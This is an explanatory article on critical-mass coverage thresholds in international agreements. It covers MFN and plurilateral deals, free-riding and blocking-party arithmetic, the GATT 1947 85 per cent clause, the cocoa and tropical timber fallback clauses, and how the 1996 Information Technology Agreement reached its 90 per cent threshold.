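# Critical-mass thresholds in plurilateral trade and international tax agreements

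## What a coverage threshold is and why negotiators use one

A coverage threshold keeps an international agreement from taking effect until its participants together account for a set share of some economic quantity. The Information Technology Agreement of 1996, for instance, required participants to account for about 90 per cent of world trade in the products it covered. Below the threshold, the agreement binds nobody, however many governments have signed it. Trade negotiators call sufficient coverage a critical mass. They look for it mostly in plurilateral agreements, which include only some members of a larger body, usually the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO has 166 members and takes most of its decisions by consensus. Tax negotiators have also used a coverage threshold, in a convention on the profits of very large multinational companies.

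### From signature to entry into force

A government usually signs a treaty first and consents to be bound by it only later, through ratification. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an ordinary signature authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the process. It also obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The interval before ratification gives the government time to seek approval at home, often from a legislature, and to pass any laws it needs. It then deposits a document recording its consent with the treaty's depositary, which for many large treaties is the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratifying.

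An agreement begins to bind the states that have accepted it when it enters into force, so a state that has ratified may not yet have any obligations under it. The agreement's final clauses normally determine when it enters into force. If they don't, the default rule under the law of treaties is that every negotiating state must consent first. The United Nations handbook on final clauses notes that no treaty deposited with the Secretary-General has ever entered into force under this rule, because universal participation is so hard to get.

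Most treaties instead take effect once a set number of states have ratified them, so Malta's ratification counts as much as China's. The tobacco control convention of 2003 needed forty ratifications, the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty, and a 1956 convention on slavery needed two.

A coverage threshold gives states different weights. Climate treaties have weighted them by emissions, and shipping conventions by the tonnage of their merchant fleets. According to the United Nations handbook, negotiators use such conditions to bring in, from the outset, the states with the largest interests in the subject, the main funders, or the states needed to carry the treaty out. The handbook also says that these conditions normally delay entry into force.

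Weights also need reference data, meaning the statistics and period used to measure each participant's share, which drafters sometimes forget to specify. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that damage the ozone layer, required ratifications representing two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, but did not define "estimated global consumption". The Secretary-General had to ask the parties for figures and obtain their confirmation before announcing that the protocol would enter into force.

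### Most-favoured-nation treatment, open and closed agreements

In trade, the case for a threshold starts from the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule in Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). As the WTO summarises it, members must give one another's products treatment "no less favourable" than they give the products of any other country. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists regulations on exports and imports and internal taxes on imported goods, as well as tariffs, among the measures the rule covers. In a paper attacking the rule, the American government's trade office, USTR (2025), explained that if country A lowers a tariff for country B, and B lowers one for A, both have to lower those tariffs for all members, unless their agreement covers "substantially all the trade" or a waiver or other exception applies. A deal on a single group of products does not cover substantially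 all trade, so the MFN rule applies to it.

The MFN rule has weakened somewhat. CSIS's *MC14*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, reports that 72 per cent of world trade is still under MFN but that discipline is eroding, largely because of American tariffs and bilateral deals. The rule remains the starting point for any agreement inside the WTO.

WTO members that want to go further than the rest can extend the benefits to every member, as WTO rules require, or ask for an exemption. In an open plurilateral they extend the benefits to every member, but only the participants take on the obligations. For tariffs and services commitments this takes no vote. Each participant writes its new commitment into its schedule, the legally binding list of its own concessions. It can make that step conditional on the others doing the same (Hoekman, Winters and Ayele, 2021, *Delivering Plurilateral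 Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization*). Other members then have three months to object. They must give reasons why the change erodes their rights or adds to their obligations, which is hard to argue about a tariff cut that benefits them.

A closed plurilateral agreement limits its benefits to participants. The Agreement on Government Procurement is a clear example, since its parties open their public purchasing to one another's suppliers and have no obligations under it to outsiders. American officials also count the Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft as closed. But Adlung and Mamdouh (2017) point out in *Plurilateral Trade Agreements* that its signatories abolished their aircraft tariffs for all members, and that the benefits reserved for signatories are mainly procedural, such as a seat on the supervising committee.

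Closed agreements are hard to bring into the WTO because they must be added to Annex 4 of its founding treaty, and a single member's objection can block that. Geneva Watch (2026), a newsletter on the negotiations, reported that in March 2026 all 166 members except India supported adding an agreement on investment facilitation. Adlung and Mamdouh, who both had careers in the WTO's secretariat, had argued years earlier that the consensus rule made open agreements the more promising route.

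USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) suggested a way around the veto. Participants would run a closed agreement among themselves for a period, perhaps five years. The agreement would then become part of the WTO's rules if participants accounted for at least "x" per cent of trade in the products covered, with members setting x at the start. The coverage threshold would replace the consent of non-participating members, a different function from the one it has in an open agreement. But India, or any other objector, would presumably have to agree to the new test first. The WTO (2026) reported that members were still discussing the role of plurilaterals in October 2026.

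### Free riding, with numbers

Free riding means receiving an agreement's benefits without accepting its obligations. Suppose a group of countries imports 100 billion dollars of a product each year, 90 billion from one another and 10 billion from outsiders. The group charges a 6 per cent tariff on these imports and agrees to abolish it.

At unchanged volumes the group gives up 6 billion a year in tariff revenue. Of that, 5.4 billion is a concession the participants make to each other, and each of them gets something back for it. The other 0.6 billion falls on the outsiders' goods. Under MFN the outsiders gain duty-free access worth up to that amount every year, while keeping whatever tariffs they charge on the participants' exports. (It is "up to" 0.6 billion because an exporter may pass part of the saving on to its customers in lower prices.)

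If outsiders supply 40 billion instead, the same decision gives them access worth up to 2.4 billion a year, two fifths of the whole concession. Firms in the participating countries must then compete at home on equal terms with much larger rivals whose own markets are still protected. The participants have also given up their bargaining power, because they can no longer offer to remove the tariff in exchange for access to the outsiders' markets. This is the core of the American complaint. USTR writes of a "serious free-rider problem" in open agreements and prefers closed ones because exclusion gives outsiders a reason to join.

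A coverage threshold lets the participants agree to the tariff cut and still avoid the 40 billion case. Each commits on condition that enough of the others do, and the agreement lapses or is put on hold if too much of the market stays out. Adlung and Mamdouh put the usual threshold at about 80 or 90 per cent of the world market. Hoekman and colleagues describe the signatories as willing to tolerate the free riding that remains, typically because they make up so much of the market that one another's concessions justify their own.

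Negotiators generally measure the participants' share of world trade, but this is only a proxy for the outsiders' share of the participants' own imports. That second share is what costs the participants money, and it was 10 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. If world imports of the product are 125 billion and the participants import 100 billion, the participants hold 80 per cent of world imports whether outsiders supply 10 billion or 40 billion of that 100 billion.

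Measuring coverage by exports has the same problem. If the outsiders sell the participants 40 billion and sell nothing to each other, the participants have 68 per cent of world exports (85 billion of 125). If the outsiders sell the participants 10 billion and get their own 25 billion of imports entirely from one another, the figure is 72 per cent (90 billion of 125). Coverage is nearly the same in both cases, although the outsiders sell the participants four times as much in the first. World share does have the practical advantage that countries' shares can be added together, because each country's share is fixed regardless of who else joins. The outsiders' share of participants' imports changes whenever the group does, so negotiators could not assign each country a fixed weight in advance.

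Low (2011) and USTR disagree about whether small outsiders matter. In *WTO Decision-Making for the Future*, Low argues that critical mass "defines itself", meaning that it exists once those prepared to go ahead think they have enough support. Anyone still outside at that point is presumably too small to undermine the deal, and Low would reserve the term "free rider" for a country whose absence could destabilise it. USTR holds that any lack of reciprocity breeds distrust. The disagreement is partly about what "free rider" means. The outsiders' 0.6 billion exists under either definition, but Low argues that it does not change what the participants want to do, which seems right for a static market.

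Low takes seriously the risk that markets will change after an agreement takes effect. An outsider that supplies 10 billion at the start may supply 40 billion fifteen years later, with the tariff still at zero and no pressure to offer anything in return. The entry condition does not prevent this, because nobody applies it again after the agreement starts. Low expects a reputation for free riding to hurt a country in other negotiations, and suggests regular reviews of whether growing economies should join, but neither has the force of the original condition.

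### The second purpose: giving up a tax

Tax negotiators worry instead that a government will give up a tax while the countries whose concessions it needs stay out of the agreement. For example, a government might collect a digital services tax (a national tax on the revenue of online businesses), mostly from companies with headquarters abroad. A new treaty would let it tax part of those companies' profits, but it would have to drop the national tax in exchange. The bargain depends on the companies' home countries giving up part of their own claim to the same profits. If the government repeals its tax and the home countries don't join, it has lost revenue in return for promises from states that had little to concede.

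No government wants to be in that position, so none wants the treaty to bind it before the main home countries have ratified. This is why the convention on Amount A has a 600-point condition. Amount A is the share of the largest multinationals' profits that customers' countries could tax under the plan led by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The treaty cannot work if a home country is absent, which is a pure case of the handbook's rationale about indispensable states. The absent country is not free-riding on other countries' concessions.

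The difference affects the choice of weights. For a tariff agreement, it makes sense to weight countries by trade. For a tax agreement of this kind, the useful weight is the number or size of the companies whose ultimate parent entity (the company at the top of the group) is in the country, because a populous country with many customers but no large multinationals matters little to whether the agreement holds.

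### Who can block

Any coverage threshold may give some participants a veto, and simple arithmetic shows which ones. Let *W* be the total weight of all the countries that count, *w* the weight of one party and *q* the threshold. If that party stays out, the most the others can assemble is *W* − *w*. The party can therefore block entry into force alone if

*W* − *w* < *q*.

With weights in percentages, *W* is 100, and a threshold of *q* per cent lets any party holding more than (100 − *q*) per cent block. Such a party is a blocking party. Take three countries that hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the total:

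| Party's share | Left without it | Threshold 60% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| 30% | 70% | cannot block | blocks | blocks |
| 20% | 80% | cannot block | cannot block | blocks |

At a 60 per cent threshold, the agreement enters into force once the largest country and either of the others join. At 75 per cent, the two largest must join, and the smallest is no longer needed. At 85 per cent, all three must join, which is the same as requiring unanimity.

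The test covers parties acting alone. At a threshold of 60 per cent, neither of the smaller countries can block the agreement by itself, but together they hold 50 per cent and can keep it out of force if both stay out. If they form a customs union and join treaties as a single bloc, the union counts as one party under the test and has a veto that neither member had before. A country with exactly 20 per cent can block under a clause requiring "more than" 80 per cent, but not under one requiring "at least" 80 per cent, because the others reach exactly 80.

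The arithmetic also limits how many blocking parties there can be. Each must hold more than (100 − *q*) per cent, and their shares cannot add up to more than 100. There can be at most two at a threshold of 60 per cent, three at 75 per cent and six at 85 per cent. Negotiators who raise the threshold to limit free riding also lower the share a country needs for a veto. At 90 per cent, outsiders can hold no more than a tenth of whatever the clause measures, and any party with more than a tenth can stop the agreement by failing to ratify it. This is true even if the party fails to ratify for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as a divided legislature.

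## Early thresholds: the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the commodity agreements

The GATT, which set the rules for most world trade until the WTO took over in 1995, had a coverage threshold of 85 per cent. Governments applied the agreement for 48 years without meeting this threshold, because they had arranged a second way to put the rules into practice. Later agreements on cocoa and tropical timber also had thresholds, and specified what would happen if governments missed them.

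### The 85 per cent clause

Under the original Article XXVI:5, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade would enter into force thirty days after acceptances had arrived from governments accounting for "eighty-five per centum of the total external trade" of the signatories of the Final Act of the 1947 negotiations. It would then bind only the governments that had accepted it. A 1955 revision kept the figure and renumbered the clause as Article XXVI:6. Papers Past, a New Zealand archive of digitised documents, holds the original wording.

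Annex H fixed each government's share of trade in advance. The shares in the 1947 table, also in Papers Past, were based on the average of trade in 1938 and in the latest twelve months on record, presumably because the war years were a poor guide. Colonies' trade counted toward the share of the country that governed them. Because India and Pakistan had separated only weeks earlier, they received a joint share of 3.3 per cent and were to agree on how to divide it.

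The 1955 revision replaced these figures with averages for 1949 to 1953. Japan was about to join, so the drafters prepared one column without it and one with it. In the column without Japan, the United States had 20.6 per cent, the United Kingdom 20.3 and France 8.7. According to *Article XXVI*, a chapter of the WTO's legal guide to the GATT, the revision took effect only in October 1957. Japan had joined by then, so the column that included it applied from the start.

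| Largest entries in Annex H (per cent) | 1947 table | Revised table, with Japan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.2 | 20.1 |
| United Kingdom | 25.7 | 19.8 |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| France | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Canada | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| West Germany | not listed | 5.2 |
| Japan | not listed | 2.3 |

At a threshold of 85 per cent, any party with more than 15 per cent can block entry into force alone. Under both tables, the United States and the United Kingdom were the only parties that could do so. Under the 1947 table, France and Canada together held 16.6 per cent, so they could also block it jointly. Under the revised table they held exactly 15.0 per cent, so the remaining governments could have reached 85 per cent without them, but not if Haiti, with 0.1 per cent, had also stayed out.

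The original clause also contained an apparently unintended veto. A colony with its own customs territory could withhold its consent and so delay acceptance by the country responsible for it, possibly forever. Governments noticed that this "might frustrate the entry into force of the Agreement" and amended the article in 1949.

Governments never revised the table again, so after forty years the clause was still measuring support with outdated percentages. In the early 1990s Japan still counted for 2.3 per cent, and countries that had joined after Japan, such as South Korea, counted for nothing.

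### Provisional application from 1948

The negotiators completed the GATT and a short Protocol of Provisional Application on 30 October 1947 (text in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*). Eight governments (Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) undertook to apply the GATT from 1 January 1948, provided that all eight signed the Protocol by 15 November 1947. Other governments could sign until the end of June 1948.

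The Protocol therefore had its own entry condition, a list of named governments instead of a percentage. The shares of the eight governments in the 1947 table add up to 81.6 per cent, slightly less than the GATT's threshold. Even this figure overstates the share covered, because the table included colonies and four of the eight at first signed only for their home territory. The eight governments were evidently willing to start with about four fifths of the trade, as long as they knew exactly who the others were.

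Under the Protocol, signatories fully applied Part I of the GATT, which contains the MFN rule and the tariff schedules, and Part III. They applied Part II, which covers matters such as internal taxes, import quotas and subsidies, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Any government could also leave on sixty days' notice.

Later members joined on similar terms through their own accession protocols. For them, the existing-legislation exception generally protected laws in force when they joined, not just those already in force in 1947. In 1949 a working party considered holding newcomers to the earlier date but decided this might discourage them from joining.

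Only Liberia, in May 1950, and Haiti, in March 1952, ever accepted the GATT definitively. Liberia withdrew from the GATT in June 1953. The 1947 table listed neither country, so their acceptances added nothing towards the 85 per cent. The revised table gave Haiti 0.1 per cent, which was the highest total ever reached under the clause.

### Why governments preferred the provisional route

One reason was that the negotiators wanted to bring in the tariff cuts quickly, and a number of delegations warned during the 1947 talks that definitive entry into force might take a long time. The negotiators also expected the arrangement to be short-lived. Governments were negotiating a charter for an International Trade Organization, whose rules would replace Part II of the GATT, and few wanted to ask their legislatures to change laws twice. The American government gave up seeking approval for the charter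 from Congress in 1950. The charter never took effect, and the temporary arrangement became permanent.

The exception for existing laws gave governments a reason to keep applying the GATT provisionally. A Brazilian law of 1945 taxed imported goods more heavily than domestic ones, which Article III of the GATT forbids. A working party examined the law in 1949 and found that Brazil's executive could not change the tax rates without new legislation from Congress. The law was therefore mandatory, and Brazil could keep the taxes for as long as it applied the GATT provisionally. If Brazil had accepted the GATT definitively and the agreement had entered into force, Brazil would have lost this defence and gained little, because other countries were already giving it their tariff cuts.

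The defence covered only laws that left the executive no choice, so a minister with the power to remove a restriction had to use it. Panels also became less sympathetic to the defence over time. In 1989 a panel on Norway's restrictions on apple and pear imports refused, four decades on, to extend it beyond its original purpose.

Governments tried to remove the obstacle in 1955 by agreeing unanimously that a country could accept the GATT definitively and still keep its existing laws if it attached a reservation to its acceptance. The country would have to list the main laws concerned, and the members would review progress every year. In principle, a government could then accept with almost no added legal burden. Two governments had already accepted definitively, and no others did so.

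This suggests that the exception alone doesn't explain the failure. Once the GATT was operating, a government that accepted it received no additional market access, but took on annual reviews and possibly a debate in its legislature. An early acceptance by a country such as Sweden would also have changed nothing unless the two blocking parties, the United States and the United Kingdom, followed. Without the United States, the others could reach at most 79.9 per cent.

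The members returned to the question of definitive application in 1965, 1977 and 1990. The European Economic Community, which did not exist when governments drew up Annex H, proposed it in 1977. By then the Community included the United Kingdom. Its members listed in the annex together held 46.5 per cent, more than twice the American share, but they still needed the United States for definitive application.

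The WTO's founding agreement eventually solved the problem by replacing the treaty with a new legal text, GATT 1994, which binds every member definitively. SUNS's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* reproduces the text, which leaves out the parts of the accession protocols that provided for provisional application and protected existing laws. The 1947 agreement ended a year after the WTO began and never entered into force under its own terms.

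### Separate thresholds for the two sides of a market

A commodity agreement covers a single product, such as cocoa, coffee or tin, and its members are the countries that export it and those that import it. Drafters often set a separate threshold for each group.

Article 57 of the International Cocoa Agreement 2010 requires at least five exporting countries that together have "at least 80 per cent of the total exports" of the countries in Annex A, and importing countries with "at least 60 per cent of total imports" as recorded in Annex B. Both annexes use averages for the three seasons from 2005/06 to 2007/08. They convert cocoa butter, powder and paste into the equivalent weight of beans, so a country's exports of butter count as the beans used to make it.

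The International Tropical Timber Agreement 2006 sets lower thresholds. Article 39, in the UK Government text, requires twelve producer governments with "at least 60 per cent of the total votes" in Annex A, and ten consumer governments accounting for "60 per cent of the global import volume of tropical timber" in 2005.

A single combined threshold would not guarantee wide participation by both exporters and importers. If the cocoa agreement had averaged the two groups' shares and required 70 per cent, it could have taken effect with every exporter but only 40 per cent of the importers' share. The earlier commodity agreements that tried to control prices needed importers to help enforce export quotas, since exporters could otherwise sell outside the quota to any willing buyer.

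The recent agreements no longer try to control prices, but their organisations still depend on both producers and consumers. In the timber organisation, each group holds half of the votes and pays half of the annual contributions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–31 October 2025* (2025), so the organisation would lose half its budget without the consumers. The preamble to UNCTAD's draft of the 2010 cocoa agreement also refers to "strategic partnerships between exporting and importing Members".

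Two thresholds also create two sets of blocking parties. A cocoa exporter needed a share of more than 20 per cent to block alone, so Côte d'Ivoire (38.75 per cent) and, narrowly, Ghana (20.98 per cent) could do so, but Indonesia (16.36 per cent) could not. Without the five-country requirement, the four largest exporters, which held 82.79 per cent, would have been enough.

On the importing side, a party needs more than 40 per cent to block the agreement. The European Union, which joins as a single party, had 53.24 per cent. It has a veto only because its members act together, since the largest share of any member was the Netherlands' 12.97 per cent. The EU could not bring the agreement into force by itself. It needed another 6.76 percentage points, which the United States, with 14.60 per cent, could have supplied alone.

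No timber producer could block the agreement's entry into force on its own. Brazil had 157 of the 1,000 votes, Indonesia 131 and Malaysia 105, so the others would have held 607 even if all three had stayed out. This is partly because votes don't simply follow trade. All fourteen African countries on the list have 17 or 18 votes, whether or not they export much timber. The treaty gives a reference year for consumers' imports, but Annex B lists the governments without import figures, so the treaty alone doesn't show which consumers could block.

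### What the fallback clauses provide

Both agreements have a fallback clause that sets out what happens if governments miss the threshold by the deadline. Each clause provides two steps, both short of definitive entry into force.

| | Cocoa 2010 | Timber 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive entry | From 1 October 2012: five exporters with 80% of exports, and importers with 60% of imports | From 1 February 2008: twelve producers with 60% of votes, and ten consumers with 60% of world imports |
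| Provisional entry | On 1 January 2011: the same shares, counting governments that had only promised to apply the agreement provisionally | Between 1 February and 1 August 2008: ten producers and seven consumers with 50% each, counting such promises |
| Meeting | If governments had not met either condition by 1 September 2011 | If governments had not met either condition on 1 September 2008 |

A government that cannot yet ratify, usually because its legislature has not finished approving the agreement, may notify the UN that it will apply the agreement provisionally, within the limits of its own law. Both treaties count these notifications towards provisional entry into force. The timber agreement also lowers the required shares from 60 to 50 per cent. The cocoa agreement keeps its shares at 80 and 60 per cent, so its test for provisional entry is easier only because a notification is sufficient.

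If governments fail this test too, those that have ratified or promised provisional application meet and may decide to put the agreement into force among themselves, definitively or provisionally, in whole or in part. Neither treaty sets a minimum share for this meeting, so in principle two governments could meet and bring the agreement into force. Under the timber agreement, a group that chooses provisional entry may meet again "from time to time" to consider making it definitive. The Amount A tax convention likewise provides for repeated meetings of the states that have ratified.

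### Cocoa: a meeting in London

The 2010 cocoa agreement did not enter into force on any of the dates set for it. *Accord international sur le cacao, 2010*, the French-language entry in the UN Treaty Collection, lists the date of each government's ratification or notification. No government had ratified or given notification by 1 January 2011, the date set for provisional entry into force. By 1 September the EU and Switzerland had done so, but no exporting country had.

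The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, eventually convened the fallback meeting in London on 19 September 2012. The 2001 agreement then in operation was due to expire at the end of that month. UNCTAD's *Report of the meeting convened pursuant to article 57, paragraph 3* (2012) put the exporters at 43.17 per cent, against a required 80, and the importers at 54.90, against 60. Nearly all of the exporters' total came from Côte d'Ivoire. The governments present that were entitled to decide agreed unanimously to bring the new agreement into force. Under UNCTAD's *Decision of the meeting convened pursuant to article 57, paragraph 3* (2012), they did so provisionally, "among themselves in whole", from 1 October.

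Most of the missing exporters had signed but not yet completed their domestic procedures. These were Brazil, Cameroon, Ghana and Indonesia, which together accounted for 43 per cent of exports. Indonesia ratified in November 2012 and Ghana in December. With Ecuador's accession in September 2013, the exporters that had fully joined accounted for 82.84 per cent of exports, which met the exporters' side of the threshold.

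Importing countries never reached the threshold. Russia ratified in 2016, which brought the combined share of the EU, Switzerland and Russia to 58.54 per cent, about one and a half percentage points short. The United States, Canada and Japan did not join.

Annex B lists Malaysia as an importer with 6.49 per cent of imports, so its ratification in August 2013 would have taken the importers past 60 per cent. But each government declares whether it is joining as an exporter or an importer. In *The International Cocoa Agreement 2010 enters into force* (2012), the International Cocoa Organization expected 29 importing members with about 55 per cent of imports between them, a total too low to include Malaysia. Malaysia probably joined as an exporter. If it did, its imports did not count, and neither did its exports, because Annex A does not list it.

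In November 2025 the UN still recorded the agreement as provisionally in force, thirteen years after the London meeting. Its members had twice extended it, most recently to 30 September 2026. Governments adopted a successor in February 2026. In July of that year, ICCO (2026) listed four signatories to the successor and no parties.

Cocoa governments had used this route before London in 2012. The United Nations' *Decision of the Meeting Convened pursuant to Article 58, Paragraph 3* (2003) records that a meeting in June 2003 put the 2001 agreement into force provisionally. A government negotiating the 2010 text would have had good reason to expect another such meeting if the percentages fell short.

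### Timber: four years of waiting

Governments missed the timber agreement's early dates for entry into force. When the period for provisional entry closed on 1 August 2008, only four producers (Malaysia, Mexico, Panama and India) had joined, with 150 of the 1,000 votes. The agreement required ten producers with 500 votes.

The next step should have been an invitation to a meeting, but the agreement's entry in the United Nations Treaty Collection, *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006*, records no decision by such a meeting. It shows that the agreement entered into force definitively on 7 December 2011, under Article 39(1). Governments had kept ratifying until they met the original threshold, almost four years after the earliest date the agreement could have entered into force.

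Benin ratified on that same day. Adding up the votes of the producers in the United Nations list of participants gives 588 without Benin and 605 with it, so Benin's 17 votes brought the agreement into force. Brazil, with 157 votes, didn't ratify until 2013. Benin could not have blocked the agreement with its 1.7 per cent of the votes, since any other producer with at least 12 votes could have taken its place.

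The timber governments lost little by waiting. The 1994 agreement continued to operate, and the organisation had already been running the new agreement's programmes as pilots for three years, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. Only the cocoa governments had a deadline, at the end of September 2012, which is probably the main reason they used their fallback clause while the timber governments waited. The timber agreement now runs until 6 December 2029, under the United Nations' *Extension of the Agreement until 6 December 2029* (2024).

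### Does a fallback clause defeat the purpose of the threshold?

The percentages had very little legal effect in the cocoa case. The agreement took effect even though exporters had reached barely half of their required share. The other parties also went ahead without Ghana, which could block entry into force under the main clause. Under the withdrawal article, if a departure takes membership below the original percentages, the members must hold a special session to review the situation, but they need not end the agreement. Since the importers had never reached their percentage, it is hard to see what this requirement adds.

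Even so, the fallback preserves the threshold protection that matters most to a government that ratifies early, which is that it won't take on obligations while too many others stay out. At a fallback meeting, it can see who has joined and decide whether that is enough, and the decision applies only to governments that agree to it. Delegates from Gabon and Guinea were not in London, and UNCTAD left both countries off the list of those adopting the decision, although each had already ratified or promised provisional application. For an early ratifier, deciding with the final numbers may be better than relying on a percentage that negotiators guessed years before.

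The fallback weakens the pressure on governments that stay out. A large exporter has to decide whether it wants the agreement if it knows the agreement will fail without it, but it can wait if it expects the others to go ahead regardless. That did little harm in cocoa, where the 2010 agreement mostly supports statistics, consultation and joint projects, and Ghana had nothing to gain from delay. In an open tariff agreement, outsiders would receive the tariff cuts while they waited. The participants could still refuse to proceed at the meeting, but a threat to refuse would become less credible each time they went ahead.

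Losing a formal veto does not always reduce a large party's power. If the EU had been absent from London, Switzerland, with 1.66 per cent, would have been the only party on the importing side. The exporters could legally have put the agreement into force with Switzerland alone, but they would have had no reason to.

The terms of provisional membership also affect whether governments later ratify. Governments in the cocoa agreement put the whole agreement into force provisionally, so a country could not gain a general exemption for its older laws by delaying ratification. Ghana and Indonesia completed ratification within three months. Under the GATT, the provisional terms were better than the definitive ones until 1955 and no worse after that. Only Liberia and Haiti ever switched from provisional to definitive terms.

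## The Information Technology Agreement of 1996

The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) committed its participants to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telephone equipment and related products. Governments concluded it in December 1996 at the WTO's first ministerial conference, in Singapore, but agreed to carry it out only if participants came to account for about 90 per cent of world trade in these products. They passed that threshold in fifteen weeks, whereas the GATT's members never reached theirs and the timber governments took almost four years longer than planned.

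### A campaign by computer makers

The idea for the agreement came from American manufacturers. During the Uruguay Round, the 1986 to 1994 negotiations that created the WTO, the United States had proposed abolishing tariffs on electronics, but the European Communities (the EU's name at the WTO until 2009) had declined to take part. According to *15 Years of the Information Technology Agreement* (2012), a history by the WTO secretariat, the EU declined because European semiconductor makers opposed the plan and because it had higher duties on some of these products, so it expected Japan and the United States to offer more in other sectors.

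The manufacturers regrouped in 1994 as the Information Technology Industry Council. They published a proposal the next year and recruited their counterparts in Europe, Japan and Canada. The American government hesitated because it did not want to antagonise the EU again so soon, but it took up the idea in April 1995. The EU and Japan replied that they already had enough to do with the results of the Uruguay Round. But by December the EU had endorsed the project at a summit with the United States.

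Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States (the Quad) began drafting the agreement in February 1996. The EU asked to join a semiconductor arrangement between Japan and the United States, and wanted compensation in other sectors. Work stopped for several months until these three settled the semiconductor question in August and September. EU governments opened formal negotiations only on 16 November, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 24 March 1997 concerning the elimination of duties* (1997). The Singapore conference ended four weeks later.

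The Quad had agreed early to leave out consumer electronics, such as televisions and video recorders, over the objections of several Asian exporters. The EU and the United States reached a deal on 11 December, and Canada and Japan endorsed it. On 13 December, ministers issued the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996).

The declaration lists fourteen parties. The European Communities represented fifteen member states, and Switzerland signed for its customs union with Liechtenstein, so the list covered 29 governments. The other twelve parties were Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Iceland, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Norway, Singapore, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. In the declaration, the parties claimed to account for "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in the products, but the WTO later put their share at about 83 per cent.

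### Why 90 per cent

The ITA was an open agreement, so countries that did not join would receive the tariff cuts too. American officials knew this and often said that the countries with the most to gain ought to join.

The WTO history traces the ITA's critical mass requirement to the "dominant supplier" rule in the US Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The act let the president cut tariffs by up to half across the board, but allowed deeper cuts only in categories of goods where the United States and the European Community together supplied 80 per cent of world exports.

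The 90 per cent figure came mainly from the EU's insistence, according to *ITP Pact Nets Less Than 90% 'Threshold'* (Raghavan, 1997), a report by a journalist who covered the talks from Geneva. That fits the EU's position. It had more reason than most to worry about exporters that stayed outside, because it still charged a 7 per cent tariff on semiconductors in 1997 and some member states wanted compensation for giving this up. In October 1996 it had named twelve economies it wanted in the agreement alongside the Quad, including China, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Eight of the twelve had joined by the end of March 1997.

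A lower threshold would also have done little to bring in new participants, because the Singapore group already accounted for 83 per cent of world trade in IT products and could have met a threshold of 80 per cent without recruiting anyone.

### What the Annex required

Under an Annex to the declaration, each government had to send the others a document by 1 March 1997 setting out, product by product, how it would change its tariffs. The Annex defines a "participant" as a government that met this deadline. The participants then had until 1 April to review one another's documents and approve them by consensus.

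Paragraph 4 contains the threshold. The participants had to meet by 1 April and would carry out the tariff cuts only if governments representing "approximately 90 per cent of world trade" in the products had notified their acceptance. The participants also had to be satisfied with the staging, meaning each government's timetable for phasing out its tariffs.

If coverage fell "somewhat short" of 90 per cent, the participants could still decide to go ahead, and could consider whether the governments that had joined accounted for the "substantial bulk" of their own trade in the products. This is arguably a better measure than a share of world trade, because it comes closer to the outsiders' share of the participants' own imports. A country that bought nearly all its computers and chips from participants would have had little reason to worry if world coverage was only 87 per cent.

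The tariff cuts would come in four equal steps, on 1 July 1997 and at the start of 1998, 1999 and 2000. A tariff of 6.9 per cent, for example, would fall to 5.2, then 3.5, then 1.7, then zero. Participants also had to abolish any other charges on these imports by 1 July 1997, unless their documents specified otherwise.

The Annex left it to the participants to decide whether they had met these conditions. A footnote required the WTO Secretariat to calculate the percentage from the most recent data available when the participants met, but the Secretariat had no power to rule on the result. Because the text used words like "approximately" and "somewhat short", the participants could probably have gone ahead at 86 or 87 per cent without anyone being able to show that they had broken the rule.

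The threshold existed only to protect participants from a bad bargain, so no one else lost protection if they were content with 87 per cent. Small participants also had some protection against large ones pressing ahead over their objections. The Annex made no provision for voting, and under the consensus rule any participant could withhold approval of another's tariff document, so Iceland formally had as much power as the United States on that point.

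The Annex had no fallback clause like those in the cocoa and timber agreements. It required participants to assess "the conclusions to be drawn" from the acceptances received, but did not specify what would happen if they concluded that too few governments had joined.

### January to April 1997

Some 50 governments came to technical meetings in Geneva between 17 and 31 January. Several wanted a longer product list. Malaysia asked for video monitors, television cameras and microphones, Norway for radar, and Australia for copper wire and optical fibre. The Quad refused, fearing that any addition would upset the balance its members had struck in Singapore, and offered to start reviewing the list in October.

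When the meetings ended, coverage was still below 90 per cent. New Zealand and Costa Rica had agreed to join, but neither traded much in these products. Raghavan reported that Malaysia, with nearly 5.5 per cent of world trade, was now likely to follow. Its factories imported chips, processed them and re-exported them. Its government was also trying to attract American technology firms, and staying out might have discouraged them.

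Malaysia and Thailand submitted tariff documents by the 1 March deadline. Two days later the WTO's director-general, Renato Ruggiero, announced that governments representing more than 90 per cent of the market had made commitments (WTO 1997). *IT Accord Now Covers 38 Nations* (Raghavan 1997) put the total at a little over 92 per cent, up from 83.4 per cent at Singapore.

The EU's Council of Ministers approved the agreement on 24 March. In the same decision, it noted that participants with about 90 per cent of world trade had notified their acceptance, and it authorised its president to notify the EU's. The 90 per cent therefore included the EU's own acceptance, which the Council had not yet sent. The outcome was evidently not in doubt by the time the participants met.

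The participants met on 25 and 26 March and approved 25 tariff documents, which covered 40 governments. The Secretariat had received 21 notifications of acceptance before the 26 March meeting and received the last four during it. The WTO's *Elimination of tariffs on computer products by year 2000 agreed* (1997) gives the participants' share as 92.5 per cent. They agreed that this share met the condition and that the cuts would begin on 1 July.

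| Date | Governments taking part | Share of world trade |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 1996 | 29 at Singapore | about 83% |
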